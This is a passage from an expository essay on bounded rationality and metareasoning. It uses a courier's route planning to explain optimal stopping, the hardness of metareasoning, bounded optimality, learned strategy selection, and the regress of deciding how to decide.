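Suppose the search goes as expected and the route is now 81 km. The easy improvements are gone, and the courier expects the next minute of searching to save only 0.75 km, or £0.30. The net value of that minute is £0.30 − £0.50 = −£0.20, so the courier stops and drives the 81 km. The shortest route might still be 75 km, but the courier expects another minute of searching to cost more than it saves.

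Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, work out the best stopping time for an answer that improves smoothly. One of their models gives a complete answer a value of 1 and lets the value of a partial answer approach it exponentially:

$$u_c(t)=1-e^{-kt}-c\,(t+t_{mm})$$

Here t is the time spent on the problem, k is how fast the answer improves and c is the cost of each second of delay. The constant t_mm is the time it takes to work out when to stop, so the model also charges for metareasoning. The reasoner should stop when one more second of improvement is worth exactly what it costs, which gives

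$$t^*=\frac{\ln(k/c)}{k}$$

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the best thinking time is 9.16 seconds and the net value is 0.23. If the penalty for delay, c, doubles to 0.08, the best time drops to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. By the same formula, once c reaches 0.1, the reasoner shouldn't think about the problem at all.

They also consider planning that makes the later work faster. For example, the phone might first sort the addresses into districts. In a second model, the loss from an unfinished answer is inversely proportional to the rate of work multiplied by the working time. Suppose the rate starts at 1, each second of planning raises it by 1, and each second of delay lowers the net value by 0.001. Their formulas then give 9 seconds of planning and 10 of work, for a net value of about 0.97. Without planning, the highest net value is about 0.94, after 32 seconds of work. Spending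 nearly half the time on planning can therefore be right, but only if the reasoner knows roughly how much the planning helps.

### Stopping one step too soon

The courier decided about each minute separately, as if it were the last. This can go wrong. Suppose the first minute will save nothing and the second will save £3.00. The first minute alone is worth −£0.50, so a courier who looks one step ahead stops immediately. Two minutes would cost £1.00 and save £3.00, for a gain of £2.00.

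This pattern occurs in real route planning. Conitzer and Sandholm note that many algorithms have a setup phase that produces no improvement, and others improve in bursts. For example, a program might exchange two legs of the route at a time until no such exchange helps, then make progress again by exchanging three at a time.

Looking one step ahead is safe when returns diminish. If each minute of thinking saves less than the one before and the harm from each minute's delay doesn't shrink, then once a minute isn't worth the delay, no later minute will be either. Horvitz and Breese warn that without diminishing returns, the reasoner may have to compare several stopping times to find the best. Even then, if the estimates are right, the one-step rule can make the courier leave too early but never too late. A minute that is worth the delay on its own is worth using whatever comes afterwards, because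 the courier can stop at the end of it.

A reasoner that looks one step ahead may also choose the wrong thing to think about. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a robot stands at a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping a hole is worth 1, but either action at the wrong kind of gap destroys the robot. Unless it is certain what the gap is, it has to walk away, which is worth 0. It can run three tests:

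- **Is the robot indoors?** If so, the gap is a staircase. If not, it could be any of the three.
- **Does a dropped object make a sound?** If so, the gap is a staircase or a hole. If not, it is a hole or a canyon.
- **Is there a way round the gap?** If so, it is a staircase or a hole. If not, it could be any of the three.

With time for one test, the robot should check whether it is indoors, because neither of the other tests can identify the gap by itself. With time for two different tests, it should drop the object first, then check whether it is indoors if it hears a sound, or look for a way round if it doesn't. This plan is worth 5/12 on average, while starting with either of the other tests is worth 1/3. A robot that looks only one step ahead would see no value in dropping the object, even though it is the best first test.

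Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call this shortcut the single-step assumption, meaning that a reasoner values each computation as if it were the last. They show that the assumption is "untenable in general", but they used it in an Othello program that searched positions in order of estimated value. The program soundly beat one using alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play which can't affect the choice of move, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions in the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about what to search. This result is good evidence that a flawed stopping rule can be useful, but only for one game and against one rival program.

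### Why perfect metareasoning is too expensive

One remedy is to look further ahead, but the number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. With ten kinds of computation to choose from, there are 100,000 sequences of five. Conitzer and Sandholm asked whether better algorithms could get around this growth, and proved that three basic problems are computationally hard.

**Dividing time between problems.** A newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It has default routes, and it knows exactly how much it would save by spending any given time on improving each city's routes. Conitzer and Sandholm, who give this example, call such a relation between time and improvement a performance profile. The company can save at most 2.5 in five hours, by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it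 could save 4 by spending them all on the third city. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't build a good plan one hour at a time.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether some division of the time reaches a given total saving is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed division is quick to check. They showed that a fast method would also solve the knapsack problem, which is to choose which items to pack when each has a weight and a value and the bag has a weight limit. In the proof, each item becomes a problem on which thinking achieves nothing for a time equal to the item's weight, then steadily improves the result until the gain equals the item's value. The difficulty therefore comes from the kind of flat start that misled the courier. If returns diminish from the beginning, the best division is easy to compute.

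This result may not matter much to the newspaper company. Conitzer and Sandholm acknowledge that it is a weak form of NP-completeness, which allows methods that are fast when the numbers are small. If the company divides its time into whole minutes, it can find the best split between two cities for every total up to 300 minutes, then add the third city. This takes fewer than 100,000 additions.

Suppose a reasoner has several possible actions and a limited budget for evaluating them, like the robot with three digging sites. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given action is among the best to evaluate first. This holds even when each action allows at most one evaluation step with two possible results, and every final value is −1, 0 or 1. They did not establish whether the general problem is harder still.

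**Choosing how to identify a situation.** The reasoner has a limited number of questions to find out what situation it is in, like the robot at the gap. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether some plan for asking them reaches a given expected utility, even when the situation fixes every answer. When a question can have several answers in the same situation, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems are harder than any NP-complete problem. Conitzer and Sandholm considered this their most significant result.

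These results concern the worst case, and the two researchers say they don't intend them as an argument against metareasoning. The results also assume a fixed budget of thinking time, and leave open the case where taking longer makes the outcome worse, as it does for the courier. But given these results, we can't defend metareasoning by claiming it always takes little computation compared with the thinking it controls. In practice, a bounded reasoner often has to choose its computations by a heuristic too.

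Programs that build machine-learning systems automatically, for example, search for a good learning method for a dataset, and testing each candidate takes time. One program, auto-sklearn, starts with methods that did well on earlier datasets. Another, ML-Plan, decides when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the most promising ones. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, count both strategies as metareasoning, though their impression is that nobody has shown that such tools do it optimally.

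### Learning what a strategy is worth

A reasoner can avoid most of the calculation by learning from experience how well its methods work. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, a 2017 paper, propose that people do this. In their model, a person notices some easily visible features of a problem and uses them to predict the payoff and the time of each available strategy. The estimated value of using strategy s on problem p is

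$$VOC(s,p)\approx\sum_k w^{(R)}_{k,s}f_k(p)-\gamma\sum_k w^{(T)}_{k,s}f_k(p)$$

where f_k(p) is the kth feature of the problem. The weights w^(R) turn features into a predicted payoff, and the weights w^(T) turn them into a predicted time. The number γ is the value of a unit of time, which the model can estimate from how fast it has been earning rewards. (When the payoff is simply right or wrong, the model predicts the probability of being right instead.) The formula doesn't subtract the value of acting now, but that would be the same for every strategy and so wouldn't affect the choice.

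After each problem, the model updates its weights by Bayesian regression, which also tracks how uncertain each weight is. To choose a strategy, it draws a random set of plausible weights and picks the strategy they predict will do best, so it sometimes tries strategies it has little data on. A courier could choose between the nearest-place rule and Concorde the same way, using features such as the number of addresses and how tightly they cluster.

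Lieder and Griffiths compared their model with three earlier ones. SSL and RELACS learn which strategy works best on average and ignore the features of individual problems. SCADS links strategies to types of problem, but it needs the types in advance.

In the first experiment, 100 people learned two methods for sorting lists of numbers, cocktail sort and merge sort, and then said which they would use on each of a series of new lists. Pilot studies with another 200 people had shown that merge sort is faster for long lists in nearly reverse order, while cocktail sort is faster for short or nearly sorted lists. Participants chose merge sort for 82% of the long reversed lists, 30% of the long nearly sorted lists and 27% of the short ones. Overall, 83% of participants chose merge sort more often where it was faster. The new model did so in 70.5% of simulations. A version of SCADS with problem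 types tailored to the experiment did so in 59%, and the other versions of the rival models did not reproduce the pattern.

The researchers chose this design because their simulations showed that the rival models would fail on it. That is a sensible way to tell theories apart, but it doesn't show how often the simpler models would go wrong in everyday life.

Two more experiments tested whether people learn how much to think. In one, 100 people chose between gambles in three four-minute blocks, and had to click to see the possible payoffs. Inspecting the payoffs wasn't worth the time, so the best policy was to choose at random when every outcome was good and skip the problem otherwise. People looked at payoffs on 37% of problems in the first block and 19% in the last. Their points per second rose, and their average reward per decision didn't change significantly.

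People might have just got bored, so the next experiment made thinking more worthwhile as it went on, by leaving low-stakes gambles as the only way to win points. Among the 144 people whose data Lieder and Griffiths kept, the share of these gambles that people examined rose from 49% to 59% and the average reward per gamble rose from 1.93 to 2.42 points, which boredom doesn't explain. In both experiments people changed their behaviour somewhat less than the model predicted.

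In the last experiment, 100 people each made 100 choices about which of two companies should get a loan. The right method for half of the choices was to follow the single most reliable rating on which the companies differed, and for the other half it was to weigh all the ratings together. The two methods always disagreed, so a person who used only one of them would have been right half the time. People made the right choice 76% of the time, improving from 70% in the first ten trials to 80% in the last ten. The new model stayed above 60% in simulations, while SSL, RELACS and SCADS did no better than chance. But people were already right 73% of the time on the first trial, and Lieder and Griffiths concede that participants may have used some other single method that works on both kinds of problem.

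The new model didn't always do best. Lieder and Griffiths fitted it to an earlier experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, in which the same strategy was best for every problem a given participant faced. SSL fitted those data better than the new model, with a mean squared error of 0.0018 against 0.0043, and SCADS did about as well as SSL. This isn't too surprising, since there is little to gain from studying each problem's features when the same strategy is always right. Lieder and Griffiths caution that the comparison assumes people had only two strategies to choose from. In a simulation of how children learn to add, their model and SCADS did about equally well.

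The experiments make it plausible that people can learn roughly what thinking is worth without calculating it each time. But most of these tasks gave participants quick feedback or let them practise every strategy. A courier who always leaves after one minute never finds out what a second minute of planning would have saved. The courier also needs to experiment, for example by letting the phone run longer on quiet mornings and recording how the route improves.

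### What the courier can claim

A courier who stops planning because the next minute is worth −£0.20 has a reason to stop, whether or not the route is the shortest. The courier is claiming only that further planning will probably cost more than it saves. If someone later finds a 75 km route, that doesn't show the courier was wrong to leave.

A courier who looked just one minute ahead can conclude only that another minute of searching isn't worth the time. To conclude that a longer search wouldn't be worthwhile either, the courier needs some reason to expect diminishing returns, such as a record of earlier searches in which progress rarely picked up again after slowing down.

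Both conclusions rest on an estimate that the courier hasn't proved, and a bad estimate can leave a reasoner worse off than if it had done no metareasoning. In Horvitz and Breese's first model, if the reasoner believes that each second of delay reduces value by 0.04 when the true figure is 0.08, it thinks for 9.16 seconds instead of 2.23. It gets a net value of about −0.13, when acting immediately would have given roughly 0. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that the estimate is right, and checking the estimate also takes time.

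## Choosing the best program for a given machine

A courier who works out whether another minute of planning is worthwhile uses part of that minute to decide. The firm that supplies the courier's phone could do this work once, before selling the phone. It would look for the program that does best on average over the mornings couriers face, and that program might search for 20 seconds and stop, without estimating anything.

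Russell and Subramanian proposed this way of judging reasoners in 1995. They thought the program was the right thing to optimise because a designer controls it directly, and controls the agent's actions and computations only through it.

### From actions to programs

They distinguish four standards of rationality, which can be illustrated with chess. A perfectly rational player always makes the best move given what it knows, and needs no time to find it. No real player can do this. A calculatively rational player eventually works out the best move, but possibly after its time has run out. A player with metalevel rationality analyses exactly the lines of play that lead to the best decision in the time allowed, but finding those lines is often harder than choosing the move. A chess program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same computer would score higher on average against the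 given opponents and under the given time limit.

In symbols, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}),\qquad V(l,M,\mathbf{E})=\sum_{E\in\mathbf{E}}p(E)\,U(l,M,E)$$

In this formula, l is a program, M is the machine that runs it, and 𝓛_M is the set of all programs M can run. The bold **E** is a set of environments, such as all the mornings a courier might face, and p(E) is the probability of a particular environment E. U(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E, including any harm from delay. V is the program's average utility, weighted by these probabilities, and "argmax" means the program with the largest V.

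At least one program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number about 20 million digits long, and at least one of them must have the best average score at chess. Russell and Subramanian concede that they cannot yet identify it.

The answer depends heavily on **E**. A program that just prints Monday's shortest route is the best one if **E** contains only that Monday.

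### Sorting mail against a deadline

Russell and Subramanian used a much simpler machine than a chess computer to show that one can prove a program bounded-optimal. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several rules for reading postcodes, each with a running time and a quality, which here is the probability that the rule reads the postcode correctly. A program is a list of rules to run in order. When time is up, the machine acts on the answer from the highest-quality rule it has finished.

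Suppose there are three rules, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The average value of some programs is then as follows:

| Program | Deadline at 6 s | Deadline at 8 s | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5-second rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7-second rule | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| All three in order | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

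With a known deadline, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality among those that finish in time. For a deadline of 6 seconds this is the 5-second rule, and for a deadline of 8 seconds it is the 7-second rule. If there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting c times its running time. All three rules gain 0.1 in quality per second, so the 7-second rule is best whenever c is below 0.1, and none of them is worth running when c is above 0.1.

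When the deadline is uncertain, the 7-second rule finishes in only 30% of cases and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second rule finishes in half of them and is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the machine runs all three rules in order, it has the 2-second rule's answer from 2 to 7 seconds and the 5-second rule's answer after that. The 7-second rule would finish at 14 seconds, which is always too late. Running all three is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

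Running the 2-second rule first protects against an early deadline but delays the 5-second rule by 2 seconds, and with these numbers the gain and the loss cancel exactly. If the 2-second rule had a quality of 0.4, running it before the 5-second rule would be worth 0.35, more than any rule alone. A courier who might have to leave at any moment could have the phone run the nearest-place rule first and then Concorde.

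Trying every list of rules soon becomes impractical. Russell and Subramanian proved that there is always a best list that runs its rules in increasing order of quality, but checking only lists in that order still leaves 2⁴⁰ of them for 40 rules, or about a trillion. Dynamic programming finds the best one in roughly n²L steps, where n is the number of rules and L is their total running time. For 40 rules with running times of 1, 2, …, 40 seconds, this is about 1.3 million steps.

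They simulated a mail sorter with 40 such rules, assuming that accuracy rises quickly with running time and then levels off. When letters arrived every 10 seconds on average, the best list did about 7% better than the best single rule on the same hardware. They also tested a rule of thumb for designers, which is to pick a rule that finishes 90% of the time before the next letter arrives. It did poorly when letters came 3 seconds apart or less, but about as well as the best single rule when they came more than 4 seconds apart.

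### What the proof takes as given

The proof shows that no other list of these rules does better, but it doesn't cover rules that nobody has supplied. If an engineer invents a rule that takes 3 seconds and has a quality of 0.6, the 5-second rule is no longer a sensible choice, although the theorem about the old set is still true.

The proof is also correct only if the designer has the right probabilities for the deadline. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time up to a maximum. The 5-second rule is better than the 7-second rule if the maximum is 10 seconds, but worse if it is more than 12 seconds. With a maximum of 15 seconds, the 7-second rule is worth 0.37 and the 5-second rule 0.33. A designer who misjudges the gaps between letters by a few seconds may therefore prove the wrong program optimal.

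The qualities must also be measured, usually by counting how often each rule is right on sample letters. Russell and Subramanian showed that if each learned rule is at most ε worse than the best possible rule with the same running time, and each quality estimate is off by at most ε_q, then the finished program is at most ε + 2ε_q worse than the best one. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may underrate the best list and overrate a worse one. With ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the program is at most 0.04 worse than the best one.

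Small errors in measurement cause only small losses, but the bound holds only with high probability and assumes that future letters resemble the sample. It also assumes that the running times and deadline probabilities are known, and the paper leaves learning them to future work.

So the designer can prove a heuristic best for its machine, but the proof depends on facts that need evidence. The phone can run the program without this evidence, but the courier's justification for relying on the phone depends on either the firm's grounds for choosing the program or the courier's own experience of seeing it work.

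### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is also fragile, because a slightly faster processor may make a different program the best one. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E})$$

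Here n measures how complex the environment is (for example, the number of places to visit), V* is a program's value in the worst environment of that complexity, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. On all sufficiently complex problems, l running on a machine k times faster does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors in running times.

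With this leeway, the designer no longer has to know the deadline. Russell and Subramanian describe a "universal" program that runs, one after another, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. With the three mail-sorting rules, it does nothing for the first deadline, runs the 2-second rule for each of the next two, and then runs the 7-second rule. On a machine four times as fast, it has the 2-second rule's answer after half a second and the 7-second rule's answer after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule gives answers at 2 and 7 seconds, so the universal program on the faster machine never has a worse answer at any given time. Russell and Subramanian proved that a factor of four is enough in general, provided each program it runs is exactly optimal for its own deadline.

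The universal program still needs a stopping rule. A signal that time is up is enough. If each second instead reduces the net value of the answer by a fixed amount, the designer has to supply an aspiration level, and the program stops once its answer is that good. This is a form of satisficing that has been proved to work, provided the level is set correctly.

The looser standard is less useful to a courier who can't get a faster phone. On the original mail-sorting machine, with the deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, the universal program has an expected value of only 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the 5-second rule. The universal program wastes 2 seconds running the same rule twice, and the 7-second rule would finish only after 11 seconds, past the latest possible deadline. Asymptotic bounded optimality is good evidence that a program's design is sound, but weak evidence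 that the program is the right one for a particular machine.

### Computing heuristics for people

If people's heuristics are good adaptations to limited thinking, we should be able to compute the best heuristics for a task and then find people using them. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) tried this with a choice between six gambles. Each gamble has a payoff for each of four possible outcomes. The participant knows how likely each outcome is, but all 24 payoffs start hidden. Each click reveals one payoff for a fee of 0 to 8 points. The participant can stop clicking at any time and pick a gamble.

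The researchers treated each click as a computation, and looked for the way of clicking that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_g \mu_g(T)-\lambda T\Big]$$

where T is the number of clicks before stopping, λ is the fee per click, and μ_g(T) is the expected payoff of gamble g given what the clicks have revealed. Payoffs that are still hidden count at their average.

An exact solution would have taken too much computing, so the researchers used an approximation. It scores each possible click by a weighted mix of three numbers, minus a weighted fee. The three numbers are the expected improvements from that click alone, from learning everything about the gamble it belongs to, and from learning all the payoffs. For each of 50 versions of the task, the researchers searched for good weights over 500 rounds, testing one set of weights per round on 10,000 simulated decisions. The resulting strategies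 are therefore the best this search found, which is a weaker result than the proof for the mail sorter.

The model used four strategies. When clicks were free, it usually looked at almost every payoff. When they weren't, it often looked only at the payoffs for the most likely outcome, a known heuristic called take-the-best. Another strategy was to check those payoffs one at a time and stop at the first that was high enough. Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths (2017) had already reported this mixture of take-the-best and satisficing in *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice*. In the fourth strategy, the model also checked the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles.

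A rough calculation shows why stopping early can be best. Suppose the likeliest outcome has a 90% chance, and payoffs average 0 points with a standard deviation of 75. If the participant has already seen a payoff of 61 points for that outcome, looking at another gamble improves the choice by about 8 points on average. With a fee of 8 points, the participant should therefore accept anything above 61. With a fee of 1 point, the threshold rises to about 134. (Both figures ignore the three unlikely outcomes.)

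Krueger and colleagues then gave the task to 2,368 people, who made 20 choices each. People used all four strategies and mostly shifted between them as the model predicted. They used take-the-best more often when one outcome was much more likely than the rest. As the fee rose from 1 to 8 points, they more often used the strategy that stops at the first good payoff. When clicks were free, they were less likely than the model to look at nearly everything.

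These comparisons leave out choices that fitted none of the four strategies, including blind choices, which people made without looking at any payoff. The model never chose blindly, but 394 people did so more than half the time. Even among the four strategies, the participants' strategy on a given trial matched the model's only slightly better than chance, with an agreement of 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants earned 57.1% as many points as the model. The researchers attribute 63% of the shortfall to choosing the wrong strategy, most often by choosing blindly when it was worth looking.

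In an earlier test with only four versions of the task, Gul, Krueger and colleagues (2018) rated people's decision-making as about 88% as good as their limited resources allowed. That figure and the larger study's 57.1% may not measure quite the same thing, but how well people score seems to depend heavily on the test. The peer-reviewed version of the larger study, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), concludes that people "generally make good use of their limited cognitive resources", which seems generous given the 57.1%. The experiment better supports the more modest claim that people adjust their heuristics in sensible directions.

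### Whether a claim of optimality can fail

Some researchers doubt that we can test whether a program is the best one for a given machine, since almost any behaviour is optimal under suitable assumptions about the time and effort involved. For example, choosing without looking at the options is the best strategy if looking takes enough time or effort.

In the 2017 study, participants could look at as many payoffs as they liked for free. Lieder and colleagues assumed a hidden cost of about 3 cents per look, which they chose to roughly match how much the participants looked. Under that assumption, choosing without looking at any payoffs was the best strategy in 56% of the low-stakes problems whose outcomes were about equally likely. Because the researchers chose the cost this way, the model's rough agreement with people on the average amount of looking is no evidence for it. Its predictions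 about which payoffs people would look at, and how this would change with the stakes, were a better test, since one number can't be adjusted to fit each of them separately.

In the larger experiment, the researchers set the fee, and people still made 3.8 fewer clicks than the model on average. Krueger and colleagues then added a hidden cost of 2.1 points per click, which made the model click as much as people did. This cost might represent the effort of moving the mouse and taking in the number. Adding it explained only 23% of the shortfall in performance, so the claim that people were making the best use of their clicks failed here even with the hidden cost. Adding a further cost for starting to look at all could account for the people who chose blindly, but with enough such additions, no result could count against the claim.

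The psychologist John Anderson foresaw this problem in 1990, when he began deriving models of the mind from an assumption of optimality. He feared that including people's mental limits, which are hard to observe, would give theorists too much freedom, so he allowed only limits that any real reasoner must have. *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) defends including more limits and compares the assumption of optimality to Newton's law of gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept the law, looked for an unseen body and found Neptune. Similarly, psychologists can assume that people are optimal and use the pattern of people's shortfalls to find limits they had overlooked.

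One example is how people sort objects into categories. The ideal method considers every possible grouping, which takes far too much computing. Adam Sanborn and colleagues found that people behave more as if they keep a single grouping in mind, chosen partly at random, and extend it as new objects arrive. This explains why the order of the objects affects people's answers. But in simulations by the philosopher Thomas Icard, keeping ten groupings in mind worked slightly better than keeping one. Icard suggested that people are still optimal because extra groupings take effort. This is right only if the effort of keeping a second grouping lowers the overall payoff by at least 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction.

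Nobody had measured that cost. Icard inferred it from people's behaviour by assuming that the behaviour was optimal, so the cost can't also be evidence that people are optimal. Fleig-Goldstein sees this danger and asks that a newly added cost improve predictions in areas beyond the one that suggested it. He calls this a challenge for future research, and until someone meets it, the comparison with Neptune is premature. Astronomers also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but the planet didn't exist and the fault was in Newton's law of gravity.

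The claim that a strategy is best under stated costs is easier to defend than the claim that it is best for a particular person, because anyone can check the calculation. The second claim also needs evidence that the person faces those costs. A courier who always takes the first route the phone finds could call the habit optimal by assuming that waiting costs £5 a minute. This assumption justifies the habit only if the courier has some other reason to believe it, such as a penalty in the delivery contract.

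## The regress of deciding how to decide

The firm looking for the best program for the courier's phone must also decide how to compare programs. It could simulate a thousand mornings for each program or give a few programs to real couriers, but it has no time to evaluate every method of comparison. The case for the program it picks therefore seems to depend on whether it chose its comparison method well. This is an example of the regress problem, in which choosing a method requires another method that must itself be chosen.

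### How much to save for retirement

*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) builds the regress from someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the simplest description of the problem, D₀, the options are amounts of money. Few people can pick the best amount at a glance, so they might follow a rule such as saving a tenth of their income, or spend a weekend on a spreadsheet. A fuller description, D₁, adds these ways of deciding to the options. The saver may also consider whether the spreadsheet is worth a weekend, so D₂ adds ways of choosing a way of deciding. D₃ adds ways of choosing among those, and so on without end.

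The reason for moving from D₀ to D₁ is also a reason to move from D₁ to D₂, so it is hard to know where to stop. This is awkward for economists who explain imperfect choices by assuming that people choose the best way of deciding. If the best choice is too hard to find, the best way of deciding may be too, and the hardness results for metareasoning suggest that it often is.

According to Thorstad, a solution should identify which of these problems the saver actually faces, show that there is normally something rational to do, and describe a problem that a person with limited abilities could face.

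### Adding levels until none is missing

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tried to describe the problem so fully that no further level of deciding how to decide could be added. His example is a choice between $100 and a prize that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. Whether the number is prime is already fixed, but someone who can't work it out has to treat the prize as uncertain. If they think there is a 60% chance that the number isn't prime, the prize is worth $120 on average, so they should prefer it to the $100.

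They could also test the number first. A perfect test would raise their average winnings to $160 (0.6 × $200 + 0.4 × $100), so it is worth up to $40. But they may not know whether their calculator can run such a test, though they might find out by buying a book of algorithms. Each new option is also uncertain, and further options may exist for reducing that uncertainty.

Let O be a set of options, U(O) the person's uncertainty about them, and D(U(O)) the set of options that includes every available way of reducing that uncertainty. Lipman looked for a set that this process leaves unchanged:

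$$O=D(U(O))$$

Lipman proved that such a set exists, but going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on isn't always enough to reach it. A procedure can start with a computation about level 1 and move up one level at a time, with no fixed stopping point. Because it draws on every level, it belongs to none of them, so Lipman has to add more levels after all the finite ones. The proof also needs a limit on how many aspects of the uncertainty a single computation can reveal. Without that limit, there would always be more computations than any description of the uncertainty could cover.

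A courier with a phone and a deadline doesn't need the extra levels. Lipman notes that the ordinary levels are enough if there is a maximum number of steps, each computation has finitely many possible results, and each reveals finitely many aspects of the uncertainty. There are still infinitely many ordinary levels, though. Thorstad doubts that such a description has much to do with the problems people face, because thinking about higher levels quickly becomes more demanding and soon brings little benefit.

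Lipman answers that the person never has to think through the levels. The theorist does, to predict what the person will choose. This is a fair reply if the aim is prediction. But Lipman also assumes that people always take the option that seems best to them, even though their perceptions may be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". In his model, a courier who is convinced for no reason that visiting addresses in alphabetical order is best, all things considered, would be choosing optimally. Lipman has shown that economists can consistently describe limited people as optimisers, but not that any of those people's methods are justified.

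### A regress that never settles

Mongin and Walliser analysed the problem before Lipman did, in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (1988). Lipman describes their approach and conclusions as quite different from his. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000), Mongin argued that the regress can make optimising irrational.

Mongin doesn't think that every infinite regress is harmful. Game theorists often assume that all the players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on forever, and nobody finds this absurd. Mongin calls a regress of decisions harmless if the recommendation stays the same from some level onwards.

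His example of a regress that may not settle is a business that pays programmers to calculate how much it should produce. Their calculation leaves out their own pay. Once the business includes that pay, a different calculation may be best, but it must also pay someone to work this out, and it counts that cost only at the next level.

Mongin proves that the regress doesn't settle under one further assumption, that a rule costs more to run the more different decisions it can lead to. Consider a courier whose best route crosses a bridge when the bridge is open and takes the ring road when it is closed. At the first level, the best rule is to check the bridge and choose accordingly. At the second level, the courier picks a rule r for each state e of the bridge, so as to reach

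$$\max_{r}\big[U(e,r(e))-C_1(e,r)\big]$$

where r(e) is the route that the rule gives, U is the value of that route and C₁ is the cost of running the rule. If the bridge is open, "always take the bridge" gives the same route as checking and costs less. If it is closed, "always take the ring road" does. So the second level replaces the checking rule with a plan that uses one fixed rule when the bridge is open and another when it is closed. But that plan also leads to two different decisions, so the third level replaces it in the same way, and so on. The regress settles only if the same route is best whatever the state of the bridge.

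Thorstad reports Mongin's result as showing that a solution exists only for a procedure that always returns the same action. He adds that such procedures are usually irrational because they ignore the evidence. Mongin's own claim is weaker. His result depends on his assumption about costs, and on the same circumstances (here the state of the bridge) affecting every level. He says that he has an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and that it works only if the burden of proof is on those who defend optimising.

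Oddly, the courier in the bridge example drives the same route at every level of the model, and only the rules change. They change because the second level picks a rule for each state separately, as if the courier already knew whether the bridge was open. Hansson and Mayer's paradox similarly used a comparison with an algorithm that goes straight to the right answer.

If the courier has to choose one rule for all mornings, as Russell and Subramanian's designer does, the result can be different. Suppose the bridge is closed on half of all mornings, the wrong route costs an extra £3.00, and checking costs £0.20. Always taking the bridge then costs £1.50 a morning on average, so checking is better. Higher levels can repeat "use the checking rule", while the rule still responds to the evidence. Mongin mentions routines of this kind, which optimise up to some level and then stop recalculating.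 He agrees that they settle, but classes them as boundedly rational rather than optimising and warns that they may be very inefficient.

### The worse hotel room

A sensible procedure can also lead to an action that doesn't look sensible. Thorstad imagines a traveller who books a conference room by satisficing, accepting any hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. The traveller rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely adequate room at the top of the price range. Satisficing may still have been a good way to choose, since it usually finds a decent room with little effort. The economist Frank Knight accepted in 1921 that it can be rational to be irrational when deliberating isn't worth the effort. Thorstad finds this too paradoxical and compares three ways of avoiding it, each of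 which also suggests an answer to the regress.

**The action inherits the rationality of the procedure.** This was Simon's view, and according to Thorstad most researchers on bounded rationality share it. If satisficing was a rational way to choose, booking the room was rational. Applied to the regress, it means finding the best option in something like Lipman's complete set and counting whatever follows from it as rational. But if someone pointed out the better room, the traveller would probably want to change the booking, which is strange if nothing was wrong with it. (A defender could reply that the traveller has now deliberated further, so a different booking has become rational.)

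The philosopher Michael Slote proposed that an action is right if it is sufficiently good, even when a better one is available. This suits small decisions such as buying vinegar, where nobody should have to spend half an hour finding the best bottle. It also makes the barely adequate hotel room acceptable. But Slote applies it to a house seller who turns down a higher price, available with no extra delay or risk, because the lower one is satisfactory. Thorstad sees no good reason to refuse the extra money, which the seller could at least give to charity. The vinegar buyer does have a good reason to settle for less, because finding a better bottle takes time.

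Jon Elster used the same idea to stop the regress. He suggested that at some level one should stop deliberating and act, and that satisficing is a rational way to do so. Thorstad replies that satisficing also involves choices, such as where to set the standard, which options to look at first, and when to lower the standard. People often deliberate about these. Elster is probably right that one has to stop somewhere, but that doesn't explain why stopping at a particular level is justified.

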